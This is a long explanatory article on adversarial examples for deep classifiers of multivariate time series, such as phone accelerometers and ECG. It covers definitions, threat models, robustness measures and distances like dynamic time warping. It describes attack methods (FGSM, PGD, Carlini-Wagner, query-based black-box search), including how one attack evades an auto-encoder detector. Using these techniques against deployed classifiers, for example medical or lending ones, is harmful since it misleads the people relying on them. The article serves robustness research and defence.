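# Adversarial examples for deep classifiers of multivariate time series: the definition, the threat model and the choice of distance

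## Multichannel signals, deep classifiers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier give it a different label. Researchers first studied the effect in photographs, but it also occurs in multivariate time series. These are recordings in which several sensors measure at the same moments, such as the acceleration of a wrist along three axes or the leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG). Deep neural networks now classify such recordings. *Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (Harford, Karim and Darabi, 2020) lists the diagnosis of cardiac ischemia, gesture recognition and the detection of faulty products among the uses of time series classifiers.

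Much of the subject depends on what counts as a "slight" change. People can compare two versions of a photograph by eye, but changes to a signal are rarely so easy to judge, and researchers disagree about how to measure their size.

### Signals, windows and class scores

The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of datasets, holds recordings from phones that volunteers wore on their waists. Each phone's accelerometer and gyroscope took three-axis readings 50 times a second while the wearer walked, went up or down stairs, sat, stood or lay down. The researchers cut the recordings into stretches of 2.56 seconds, or 128 readings. A stretch from the accelerometer alone is a table of numbers with three rows, one per axis, and 128 columns, one per time step. Each row is a channel, and the whole table is a window. The classifier has to identify which of the six activities the wearer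 was doing.

*Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) represents a window with n channels and T time steps as a matrix $X \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times T}$. Adding the gyroscope raises n from 3 to 6. T depends on both the sampling rate and the duration. The iPhones in *Activity Classification Using Smartphone Gyroscope and Accelerometer Data* (2019) collect 10 readings a second, so the same 2.56 seconds would fill only about 25 columns.

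A phone produces a continuous stream of readings, which is usually divided with a sliding window. The classifier receives T consecutive readings, then the window moves forward by a fixed number of readings and the process repeats. *Human Activity Recognition* explains that a single reading reveals almost nothing about what a person is doing, while a run of them can reveal a good deal. For a periodic signal such as walking, the window should cover at least one period, but longer windows delay the answer. *Window Size Impact in Human Activity Recognition* (Banos, Galvez and colleagues, 2014) found no clear consensus on length and noted that most designers reuse figures from earlier work. The UCI windows overlap by half, so a new one starts every 64 readings and almost every reading falls into two windows. An attacker who tampers with such a stream live therefore changes two inputs at once.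 This complication does not arise when a benchmark supplies its windows already cut.

A deep classifier F takes X and returns a label. Internally it computes one number per class, the class score $S_y(X)$, and picks the class with the largest:

$$F(X) = \arg\max_y S_y(X).$$

The literature also calls these scores logits. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1, which researchers treat as probabilities. The fully convolutional network that Harford and colleagues attacked is typical. It has three layers of short filters (128, 256 and 128 of them, with lengths 8, 5 and 3), then a step that averages each filter's output over the whole window, then softmax. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss $L(X, y)$, which grows as the probability of the correct class $y$ falls. It uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. An attacker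 needs the derivatives of the same loss with respect to the readings in $X$, which ordinary deep-learning software computes just as easily.

### z-normalisation

Many researchers rescale the data before any of this. In z-normalisation they subtract from each channel i its mean $\mu_i$ over the window and divide by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,t} = \frac{X_{i,t} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

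Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), in *The UCR Time Series Archive*, defend normalisation with the GunPoint dataset, in which a camera tracked an actor's hand. A classifier could gain a little accuracy by using the absolute height of the hand, but it would lose a lot if the camera were zoomed in or an actor wore high heels in a second recording session. Neither change would affect the normalised data.

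Dau and colleagues concede that normalisation does harm in some cases, which they believe are very rare. Activity recognition is probably one of them. The accelerometer in a phone worn at the waist registers gravity as well as movement, and the direction of gravity relative to the phone is a good clue to whether the wearer is standing or lying down. Subtracting each channel's mean removes most of that information.

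The rescaling also changes what counts as a small perturbation. A limit of 0.1 on a normalised channel means a tenth of that channel's standard deviation, which may be a sizeable acceleration during a brisk walk and a tiny one while the wearer sits still. Belkhouja and colleagues also point out that normalisation doesn't remove differences between signals caused by a shift or a stretch in time.

### The UCR and UEA archives

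Most experiments in the field use data from two public archives. The University of California, Riverside (UCR) released the first in 2002 with 16 datasets, and it had grown to 128 by 2018, all of them single-channel. *The UEA multivariate time series classification archive, 2018* (Bagnall, Dau and colleagues, 2018) introduced the second, which has 30 multichannel datasets and is named after the University of East Anglia. *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (Middlehurst, Rushbrooke and colleagues, 2026) has since expanded this second archive to 133 problems and renamed it Multiverse. Researchers also use data from outside the archives, such as the WISDM phone-accelerometer recordings, which go back to *Activity Recognition using Cell Phone Accelerometers* (Kwapisz, Weiss and Moore, 2010).

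Belkhouja and colleagues chose five of the original 30 multichannel datasets for their main results, and the five give a fair idea of the range:

| Dataset | Source of the signal | Channels (n) | Time steps (T) | Classes | Training / test windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtrialFibrillation | ECG | 2 | 640 | 3 | 15 / 15 |
| Epilepsy | Wrist accelerometer | 3 | 206 | 4 | 137 / 138 |
| ERing | Electric-field sensing ring | 4 | 65 | 6 | 30 / 30 |
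| Heartbeat | Heart sounds | 61 | 405 | 2 | 204 / 205 |
| RacketSports | Smartwatch accelerometer and gyroscope | 6 | 30 | 4 | 151 / 152 |

These sets are small. AtrialFibrillation has only 15 test windows, so classifying one more or one fewer correctly changes the accuracy by almost seven percentage points. The names can also be misleading, because healthy participants mimicked the seizures in Epilepsy, following a protocol that a medical expert had defined.

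The single-channel archive has drawn sharper criticism. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) traced all 128 UCR datasets to their origins and judged that 52 of them pose no real prediction problem. The title refers to a study of whether airway pressure reveals bleeding in pigs, which the archive turned into the task of identifying which of 52 pigs produced a trace. They also found that in 41 datasets the test set was not independent of the training set. Neither count covers the multichannel archive, but poor labels make a robustness score less meaningful on any benchmark of this kind.

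### Discovery in image classifiers

Research on adversarial examples began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. They found such a change, usually too faint to notice, for every network and sample they tried, and coined the term "adversarial examples".

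On images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, crafted changes averaging 0.058 in size reduced one small network's training-set accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in that network, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 produced an error rate of 5%. The direction of the change therefore mattered far more than its size. Some of the altered images also caused errors in networks they were not designed for, though less often than later accounts suggest. Between two similar small networks, the rate was 6.6% one way and 20.3% the other.

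Computer-security researchers independently developed much the same method. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradient descent on a malware detector's score to alter a malicious PDF file until the detector classified it as harmless, while keeping the file within a maximum distance of the original. They argued that the right distance depends on the application and should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. Most later work on images did not follow this advice.

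Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why tiny changes have such large effects that needs only a linear score, a weighted sum of the input's N entries. Suppose the attacker moves every entry by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each move raises the score, and the total rise is ε times N times the average size of a weight. For a given average weight size, the rise therefore grows in proportion to N, even though each entry changes by only ε.

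The same arithmetic applies to signals. A 3 by 128 window has 384 entries. If the weights have size 0.05 and the attacker moves every entry by ε = 0.1 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 1.92. If the attacker picked the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.1, roughly twenty times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

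### How a gradient finds a harmful perturbation

That argument leads straight to the simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each reading whether raising or lowering it would make the classifier do worse, and moves every reading by ε in the harmful direction:

$$X' = X + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(X, y)\big).$$

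With one gradient computation per image and ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a simple linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of handwritten digit test images and a deeper network misclassify 89.4%.

A single step trusts the gradient at X to hold all the way to X′, and in a deep network it often does not. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard tool, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

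$$X^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(X^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_X L(X^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

The symbol Π stands for projection. Whenever a step leaves the set of allowed signals, the attacker replaces the result with the nearest signal inside the set. If no reading may change by more than ε, projection just clips each reading to its permitted range.

PGD can get stuck, so attackers usually restart it from several random points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of about ten images and found that the final losses for each image clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. Their evidence is good for the image networks they tested, but it does not rule out a rare point with a much higher loss that every run missed, and a failed attack never proves that a classifier is safe.

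Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round. Their attacker fixes no limit in advance and looks for the closest input that receives a chosen target label:

$$\min_{X'} \; D(X, X') + c\, f(X').$$

D measures the distance from the original. The label term f is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class, so it falls to zero when the two scores are equal. An optional margin makes the attack continue until the target's score is higher by a set amount. The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the search stays near X and the label never changes. If it is too large, the label term dominates and the search ends up further away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. The best of the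 seven label terms they tried gave distances about a third of those from the worst.

All three methods are still in use. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) compare their attack on time series with the fast gradient sign method and its iterated form. For signals, though, the Carlini-Wagner form has a practical advantage, because its distance is a separate term that researchers can replace. Belkhouja and colleagues kept the label term and replaced the usual distance with dynamic time warping, which aligns two signals in time before comparing them. Changing the distance in PGD requires a way to project onto the new set of allowed signals, and for many distances no fast projection exists.

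### How signals differ from images

The columns of X come in a fixed order, and neighbouring readings depend on each other. The fast gradient sign method does not account for this, so it can push one reading up by ε and the next down by ε. At 50 readings a second, this adds a jagged edge that no human body would produce. The method adds a similar speckle to images, but people don't notice it when ε is small. Baronov and colleagues therefore list smoothness and physical plausibility among the constraints that an attack on time series should satisfy.

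Timing also varies in harmless ways. Dau and colleagues mention that a natural gait cycle can vary by at least 10% in duration, so two windows of ordinary walking may differ widely when compared column by column. On some benchmarks, however, time order matters little. Swelam and colleagues cite an experiment that shuffled the time steps of every series in a dataset in the same way. Accuracy barely changed on roughly a third of 112 UCR datasets. A classifier can evidently do well on those datasets from the values at fixed positions, so they are poorly suited to studying changes in timing.

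The channels of a time series can also have different units, whereas every pixel in an image uses the same brightness scale. In a phone, the accelerometer measures acceleration in multiples of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and the gyroscope measures speed of rotation. An ε of 0.1 on the raw values then permits a change of about 1 m/s² in one channel and, if the gyroscope works in radians, about 6 degrees per second in another. These changes need not be equally small. Normalising each channel removes the units but makes the permitted change depend on how much the channel varied during that window.

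The last difference is that few people can read a raw trace. Carlini and Wagner could justify their distances as reasonable, though imperfect, approximations of human perception. Cardiologists do read ECGs, but hardly anyone can tell from three accelerometer curves whether the wearer was walking or climbing stairs. The labels for the UCI recordings came from video. There is no video of a window that an attacker has altered, so the experimenter has to assume that the original label still applies, and the only support for that assumption is the distance between the two signals.

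## The definition and the threat model around it

The assumption that an altered signal keeps its label is easy to overlook, because the true label does not appear in the usual definition of an adversarial example. Belkhouja and colleagues call a signal $X_{adv}$ an adversarial example of X if

$$\mathrm{DIST}(X_{adv}, X) \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad F(X_{adv}) \ne F(X).$$

The inequality on the left keeps the two signals close, and the condition on the right requires the classifier to give them different labels.

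### The definition, symbol by symbol

X is the original window, an n by T matrix of readings, and $X_{adv}$ is another matrix of the same shape. The definition does not require that a sensor could have produced $X_{adv}$.

DIST takes two windows and returns a number, which is zero if they are identical. Belkhouja and colleagues leave DIST unspecified in the definition and later use dynamic time warping. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* (Belkhouja and Doppa, 2022) gives the same definition with a norm in place of DIST and a bound ε, then replaces the norm with limits on statistics such as the mean.

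δ is the distance bound, and the signals within it form the neighbourhood of X. A value of δ means little without knowing DIST and the units of the readings. Some definitions give no numerical bound. *Correlation Analysis of Adversarial Attack in Time Series Classification* (2024) requires only that the squared size of the perturbation be much smaller than that of the signal, so readers can't check whether a borderline case qualifies.

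F is one trained classifier with fixed parameters. The same altered signal can fool one network but not another, and retraining a network changes which signals fool it. The definition depends only on which class has the highest probability. In a two-class problem, a perturbation that lowers the predicted class's probability from 50.1% to 49.9% therefore counts as adversarial, but one that lowers it from 99% to 51% does not.

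Norms and dynamic time warping give the same distance in both directions, so if $X_{adv}$ is an adversarial example of X, then X is also an adversarial example of $X_{adv}$. The definition requires two similar signals to have different predicted labels, but it doesn't specify which label is wrong. Any two windows with different predicted labels are adversarial examples of each other if δ is at least the distance between them, even if the classifier is right about both.

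An attacker may also want the classifier to output a particular label. The targeted definition replaces the label-change condition with $F(X_{adv}) = y_{target}$, where $y_{target}$ is a label other than $F(X)$. Belkhouja and colleagues search for such signals with Carlini and Wagner's label term, including its optional margin.

Both groups recognize that the true label matters, but only in remarks outside the formal condition. Belkhouja and colleagues note that adversarial examples depend on the concept the classifier is meant to learn, because that concept determines which changes the classifier should ignore. Belkhouja and Doppa add, next to their definition, that a valid example should stay within "the semantic space of the true class label".

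### Three conditions on the label

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare with F(X′), the classifier's prediction for the altered signal X′. The comparison can be with the original prediction F(X), the original signal's true label c(X), or the altered signal's true label c(X′).

The three conditions give different results when the classifier's original prediction is wrong. Suppose someone wearing a phone is climbing stairs and the classifier labels the window as walking downstairs. A small perturbation changes the label to walking upstairs, which is correct. The altered window still meets Belkhouja and colleagues' definition because the prediction has changed. The conditions that compare predictions with true labels do not count the altered window, but they do count the original window as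 a failure at distance zero. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) states explicitly that, under the prediction-change definition, the original prediction may be wrong and the new one may be right.

They also give different results when the perturbation changes the true class. Suppose the classifier correctly predicts that the wearer is standing. With a large enough δ, an attacker can shift the constant pull of gravity from one accelerometer axis to another until the readings match those of someone lying down. The classifier then outputs "lying down", which differs from its original prediction and from the original's label but is correct for the perturbed signal.

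| Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Condition | Wrong at first, then corrected | True class changes, prediction follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | F(X′) ≠ F(X) | counts | counts |
| Corrupted instance | F(X′) ≠ c(X) | does not count | counts |
| Error region | F(X′) ≠ c(X′) | does not count | does not count |

The example of the standing wearer also shows that the "true label" of an edited recording can be ambiguous. If the attacker only edited stored readings, the wearer was still standing, and a doctor who relies on the monitor wants that answer. This is a reason to use the corrupted-instance condition. But a person who was lying down could have produced the same readings, and no classifier that sees only the readings can be right about both people. The error-region condition does not count the answer "lying down" as a mistake.

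All three conditions agree if two assumptions hold. The first is that the classifier labels every original correctly, which researchers can ensure by discarding the windows it gets wrong. The second, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, is that every signal in an original's neighbourhood has the same true label as the original. Whether truth proximity holds depends on DIST and δ, and checking it requires new labels for altered signals.

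Diochnos and colleagues analysed a toy problem in which the conditions give very different measures of robustness. The inputs are strings of random bits, and the distance is the number of bits that differ. Suppose the right answer is yes whenever four particular bits are all 1, but the classifier answers yes only if sixteen other bits are 1 as well. By their formula, changing the classifier's prediction takes about ten flips on average. Making it wrong takes only about two, because an attacker can set the four relevant bits to 1, which makes the right answer yes while the classifier still answers no. Judged by changes in prediction, the classifier therefore seems about five times as robust as it is.

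The opposite error is also possible, because the other conditions can make a perfect classifier look fragile when some inputs lie close to a real boundary between classes. Such a classifier has no adversarial examples under the error-region condition, however large δ is. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend the error-region condition as the default and treat the others as approximations to it for when nobody knows the true label of the altered input.

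This is nearly always the case with signals, so experiments use the approximations instead, sometimes more than one. Belkhouja and colleagues define adversarial examples by a change in prediction, but judge adversarially trained networks by whether they give altered signals their "ground-truth" labels. These are presumably the labels of the original signals, which makes this the corrupted-instance condition.

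### Robust accuracy, failed attacks and certificates

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly throughout their neighbourhoods. For N test windows $X_i$ with labels $y_i$,

$$RA(\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[F(X') = y_i \text{ for every } X' \text{ with } \mathrm{DIST}(X', X_i) \le \delta\big].$$

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. At δ = 0 the formula gives ordinary accuracy, and its value cannot rise as δ grows.

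Researchers cannot test every signal in a neighbourhood, so they usually run an attack on each window and count the windows that are still classified correctly. A successful attack proves that a window is not robust by producing a misclassified signal that anyone can check. A failed attack shows only that one search, with its particular starting points and number of steps, found no such signal, so the share of windows still classified correctly is an upper limit on robust accuracy.

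An experiment at the particle-physics laboratory CERN shows how loose this limit can be. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that reads two radiation monitors and helps operators align a crystal in the beam. They ran PGD on the same 296 test windows with identical settings in two standard software libraries. 83.8% of the windows survived the attack with one library and 79.4% with the other. The weaker run therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 13 windows, and the number that both runs missed is unknown.

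The label condition also affects these figures. Fink and colleagues count a window as robust if the attack fails to change the prediction, even if the prediction was wrong. The network classified about 93.9% of the unaltered windows correctly and got 18 wrong. If all 18 kept their wrong labels under attack, the share classified correctly both before and after the attack would be about 73%, not 79.4%.

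A certificate is a proof that F gives the same label to every signal in a neighbourhood. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) contrasts this with adversarial training, which is the most practical defence but comes with no theoretical guarantee. Belkhouja and Doppa distinguish two families of certification methods. Exact methods determine whether an adversarial example exists, but they do not scale to large networks, because the problem is NP-complete and the running time can explode. Conservative methods either confirm that a window is safe or return no verdict. A missing certificate thus proves as little as a failed attack, and the two give limits on opposite sides:

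$$\text{share certified and correct} \;\le\; RA(\delta) \;\le\; \text{share surviving the attack}.$$

Each certificate holds for a single choice of DIST and δ. It shows that the classifier's label is constant within the neighbourhood they define, but not that the label is correct or that the true class stays the same there. Methods based on random noise, such as Belkhouja and Doppa's, estimate the classifier's behaviour from a finite number of samples, so their certificates have some chance of being wrong.

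### What the attacker wants

The definition concerns only whether a harmful signal exists. Diochnos and colleagues point out that one may exist even if no feasible computation would find it. A threat model adds assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, the three categories used in the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025).

An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the classifier's label at all, while a targeted attack must change it to a particular label. For a given δ, the targeted attack is at least as hard, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The two goals are the same in two-class problems such as the Heartbeat dataset.

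Where there are more classes, which class is mistaken for which often matters more than the error rate. At CERN, a false report that the crystal is aligned could make operators stop the scan too early and leave the equipment working below its best, whereas a missed alignment only means they have to run another scan. Untargeted robust accuracy counts both mistakes equally.

### What the attacker knows

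A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can compute exact gradients. This is the most common assumption in the field, but it is often unrealistic. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) reviewed 127 papers and scored the realism of their threat models from 1 to 3. Most of the studies assumed white-box access, and the average score was 1.7.

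Black-box attackers don't know the classifier's parameters, but some can send it inputs and observe the outputs. If the classifier returns a probability for each class, the attacker can see whether a tiny change to the input helped. If it returns only the label, most tiny changes have no visible effect, so the attacker has to search for the boundary where the label switches.

*SAFE* (2026) tested classifiers of electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity) with both kinds of attack. The label-only method, RayS, moves every reading up or down by the same amount and searches for the pattern of ups and downs that changes the label with the smallest amount. *SAFE* limited black-box perturbations to a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, twice the limit for white-box attacks, on the grounds that black-box attackers have less information. This is a fair way to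 compensate for the difference, but it means the success rates of the two groups at their upper limits are not directly comparable.

Without queries, the attacker has to rely on a surrogate, a separate network whose parameters are available. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes this procedure for images. The attacker crafts adversarial examples on the surrogate and hopes that they transfer to the target. Belkhouja and colleagues tested their attack this way. Every signal received its target label on the network used to craft it, and the attack was still highly effective in most cases on a network with a different architecture. But transfer is unreliable between wearable sensors, where the survey of 127 papers found rates from 0% to over 80%, depending on the type of sensor and its place on the body.

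### What the attacker can change

An attacker may control only one of several sensors, or only a short stretch of the recording, and the attack can still be effective. *Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) cites an EEG attack called SAGA that alters 5% of the data, spread over a few channels and time steps, and lowers accuracy by 77% on average.

Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each window, but a universal attack applies one transformation to all of them, so the attacker can prepare it in advance. Belkhouja and Doppa fit a polynomial that turns any input into an altered signal, and require that the altered signals receive the target label with probability above $1 - e_t$. Here $e_t$ is a tolerated error rate, so the attack may fail on some inputs.

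A pattern prepared in advance is particularly useful in a live stream. PGD needs the complete window before it can compute a gradient, but someone tampering with a sensor in real time has to choose each change before the later readings exist and cannot revise it afterward. A prepared pattern avoids computing gradients during the attack, but it still has to line up with the windows. In the UCI phone data, windows of 128 readings start every 64 readings. A repeating 128-reading pattern would line up with every other window and be out of step by half its length in the windows between. A pattern that repeats every 64 readings would look the same in all of them, provided the attacker knows when the windows start.

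DIST and δ specify only part of the threat model. They limit the size of the change, and a suitable DIST can also restrict where it falls. If DIST counts altered readings, δ limits their number. If DIST is infinite whenever a certain channel changes, the attacker cannot change that channel. The label condition specifies the attacker's goal. The remaining assumptions must be stated separately: what the attacker knows, how many queries are allowed, whether one perturbation must work for many inputs, and whether the attacker must act without seeing future readings.

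Two attackers with the same δ can have very different success rates, so a classifier's resistance to a weak attacker is poor evidence that it will resist a strong one. A robustness certificate is more general because it covers every signal within δ of the input, regardless of how an attacker might find it. For the same reason, it can understate robustness on a live stream, where the attacker can't produce many of those signals.

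### A black-box attack in detail

In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification* (2023), Ding, Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who can send inputs to a classifier and read its predictions, but doesn't know its architecture or parameters. Their example is a lending platform that uses a network to judge loan applications from the applicant's transaction history. An applicant could alter recent transactions, submit the history a few times, and use the platform's decisions to learn how to get approved.

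In the threat model of Ding and colleagues, the attacker must also evade a detector. The detector is an auto-encoder, a network trained to compress and then reconstruct normal signals, and it treats signals that it reconstructs badly as suspicious. Ding and colleagues note that such a detector catches 95% of adversarial examples in some tasks. Their attack, BlackTreeS, changes as few readings as possible to evade it.

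Without access to gradients, the attacker estimates them from differences in the output. Let r(X) be the loss for the target label, computed from the returned probabilities, and let $E_{i,t}$ be a matrix with a 1 at channel i and time step t and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial X_{i,t}} \approx \frac{r(X + \eta E_{i,t}) - r(X)}{\eta}$$

for a small number η. This needs probabilities, because a change of one reading by η would rarely alter the label.

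Earlier black-box methods saved queries by slightly changing all the readings at once in random directions. Ding and colleagues show how this can misestimate the gradient, using the function $x_1 x_2$, whose gradient at (2, 3) is (3, 2). A probe along (1, −1) gives the estimate (1, −1), whose second component has the wrong sign. A probe along (1, 1) gives (5, 5), and the mean of the two estimates is exactly (3, 2). But with hundreds of readings, an accurate average takes many probes. Ding and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, than in convolutional ones.

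Probing each reading separately is accurate but takes many probes. The main dataset, UWave, has 3 channels and 315 time steps, so a full gradient takes 945. BlackTreeS therefore first searches for the time steps that most affect the output. It divides the window into large regions, shifts all the readings in each region slightly, and records how much the output changes. It keeps the 20 most influential regions, splits each into four, and repeats the process until it has 20 single positions. It then estimates gradients at those positions only. If the label has not changed, it starts another round with 20 more positions, up to 100 in total.

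By their formula, one round of the search takes about 330 queries on UWave, which is far fewer than 945 but still many more than a loan applicant could plausibly submit. The access assumption fits an online service better, though Ding and colleagues note that such services usually limit the rate of queries and may charge for them.

They attacked five networks with ε = 0.3. An attack succeeded if the network output the chosen target label. These are some of the results on UWave, which has 8 classes and 88 test windows:

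| Attack | Access to the target | Success, LSTM (recurrent) | Success, CNN (convolutional) | Mean success, five networks | Mean share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | White-box | 21.6% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| Substitute network | Queries to train a copy | 6.8% | 33.0% | 10.9% | 99.8% |
| AutoZOOM | Queries, random directions | 19.3% | 100% | 52.3% | 91.8% |
| BlackTreeS | Queries, selected positions | 27.3% | 100% | 57.5% | 14.3% |

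The clearest gain is in evading the detector. The improvement in success over AutoZOOM is small in absolute terms, with 24 windows against 17 on the LSTM (27.3% against 19.3%). The tree search seems to matter, because when Ding and colleagues picked the positions at random instead, mean success fell to 27.5% and the share detected rose to 49.8%.

Two black-box attacks beat PGD, which is odd because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including running BlackTreeS. The PGD figures therefore can't represent the best possible white-box attack. PGD may have had too few steps or restarts. The budgets may also have differed, because the BlackTreeS algorithm, as printed, clips each step to ε rather than the total change, so several steps could add up to more than 0.3.

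The substitute network did much worse than the transfer results of Belkhouja and colleagues suggest. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the variety of architectures, which makes it hard to imitate one network with another. The distance probably matters too, since dynamic time warping allows larger changes to individual readings than a limit of 0.3 does.

### Black-box attacks since then

In 2022, Shen, Yao and colleagues proposed three black-box attacks on multichannel networks in *Query-Efficient and Imperceptible Attacks on Multivariate Time Series DNN Models*, aiming for few queries and hard-to-notice changes. Ding and colleagues later presented their work as the first to reveal effective and stealthy black-box attacks on deep time series classifiers. That claim holds only if it is limited to stealthy attacks, and it may not hold even then, since the 2022 attacks were also designed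 to be hard to notice.

Later comparisons put BlackTreeS closer to what one would expect of an attack without exact gradients. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) used it as a baseline alongside PGD. Exact gradients helped on the LowVar dataset, where PGD succeeded 85% of the time and BlackTreeS 74%. They made no clear difference on SeqComb-UV, where PGD succeeded 50% of the time and BlackTreeS 52%, a gap within the margin of error.

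Other researchers have tried to avoid querying the target during the attack. Baronov and colleagues train a second network, a generator, to turn a signal into a perturbation in a single pass. They describe the setting as black-box, but training the generator requires the target's gradients at every step. A variant learns from a stored batch of perturbations made with the iterated fast gradient sign method, which also requires the target's gradients. The attacker therefore needs white-box access during preparation and no access afterwards. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Attack Method for Multivariate Time Series Classification Based on AdvGAN*, also use a generator to attack multichannel classifiers, because white-box attacks depend on the target's parameters, training data and gradients. A threat model for such methods should specify the attacker's access at each stage.

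*Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) notes that many black-box attacks on time series still need responses from the target. Attacks on forecasting networks, which predict future values rather than a class, have used both queries and transfer. *TSFAdv* (2026) reduces the number of queries by concentrating on the frequencies to which the forecast is most sensitive. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) relies on transfer from a surrogate, and its attack increased the forecasting error of three other models by nearly twice as much as the next best method did.

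An attacker's queries can also reveal the attack, because many of them are almost identical. In tests on images, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) detected attacks after an average of 20 queries on one dataset and 45 on another. If detection were as fast on signals, BlackTreeS would be detected long before it finished one round of its search. But an earlier detector in the same tests raised false alarms over harmless images that resembled each other, such as successive stills from a camera. Overlapping windows from a single sensor also resemble each other, so they could cause the same problem. Detectors of this kind make the query count as important to an attacker as δ. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) advise researchers to report the query and computing budgets of every black-box test.

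## How a distance says which changes to ignore

However much an attacker knows, DIST and δ determine what researchers demand of the classifier. If every change of label within δ of X is a fault, a faultless classifier must be constant there:

$$F(X') = F(X) \quad \text{for every } X' \text{ with } \mathrm{DIST}(X', X) \le \delta.$$

A function is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. The condition therefore requires the classifier to be invariant to every change that keeps the signal within δ of X.

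This condition is reasonable only under truth proximity, which means that the true label is invariant to the same changes. This is why Belkhouja and colleagues remark that adversarial examples depend on the concept to be learned. If the neighbourhood of X contains a signal of another true class, a classifier that meets the condition must mislabel at least one of the two signals. Only a suitable choice of DIST and δ can keep such signals out of the neighbourhood.

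### Signals at distance zero

Reducing δ weakens the requirement that the classifier give the same label to every signal within distance δ of X, but some of that requirement may remain even at δ = 0. Under a norm, only X itself is at distance zero from X. Other distances can be zero between two different signals, and a classifier that labels those two differently fails the requirement whatever δ is.

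Dynamic time warping (DTW) can match one reading with several in the other signal, so a signal is at distance zero from a copy of itself with some readings repeated. *Making the Dynamic Time Warping Distance Warping-Invariant* (Jain, 2019) proves that signals at DTW distance zero from each other form separate families. Each family has one shortest member, the condensed form, and the others repeat some of its readings.

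The single-channel window X = (0,0,1,0,0) contains one pulse. Its condensed form is (0,1,0), which it shares with five other windows of the same length, including (0,1,0,0,0) and the wide pulse (0,1,1,1,0). The DTW distance between any two of these six windows is zero, so a researcher who chooses DTW requires the classifier to give them all the same label, whatever the value of δ.

δ then extends the demand to other signals, though not always evenly. Jain showed that two signals at DTW zero from each other can lie at different distances from a third. With squared differences, the taller pulse (0,0,1.5,0,0) is 0.25 from X but 0.75 from the wide pulse, because its peak must pay for a mismatch with each of three 1s. At δ = 0.5 it belongs to one neighbourhood and not the other. Jain's remedy is to collapse every run of equal readings before applying DTW, which makes both distances 0.25. Nearest-neighbour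 classifiers had practically the same error rates with either version, so the unevenness seems to do little harm to accuracy. It can still affect a robustness score, which may depend on which of two supposedly equivalent windows happens to be in the test set.

### One pulse, three changes

The table compares X = (0,0,1,0,0) with three altered pulses at δ = 0.5. Euclidean distance and DTW use squared differences. The last column gives a simple feature distance, the larger of the changes in mean and standard deviation.

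| Altered pulse | Squared Euclidean distance | DTW | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step later, (0,0,0,1,0) | 2, outside | 0, inside | 0, inside |
| Taller, (0,0,1.5,0,0) | 0.25, inside | 0.25, inside | 0.2, inside |
| At the first step, (1,0,0,0,0) | 2, outside | 2, outside | 0, inside |

Moving the pulse one step changes two readings by 1 each, so the squared Euclidean distance is 2. DTW removes the whole difference by stretching the zeros before the pulse. It cannot do this for the pulse at the first step, because it always matches the signals' first readings with each other. That mismatch adds 1 to the distance, and aligning the original pulse adds another 1.

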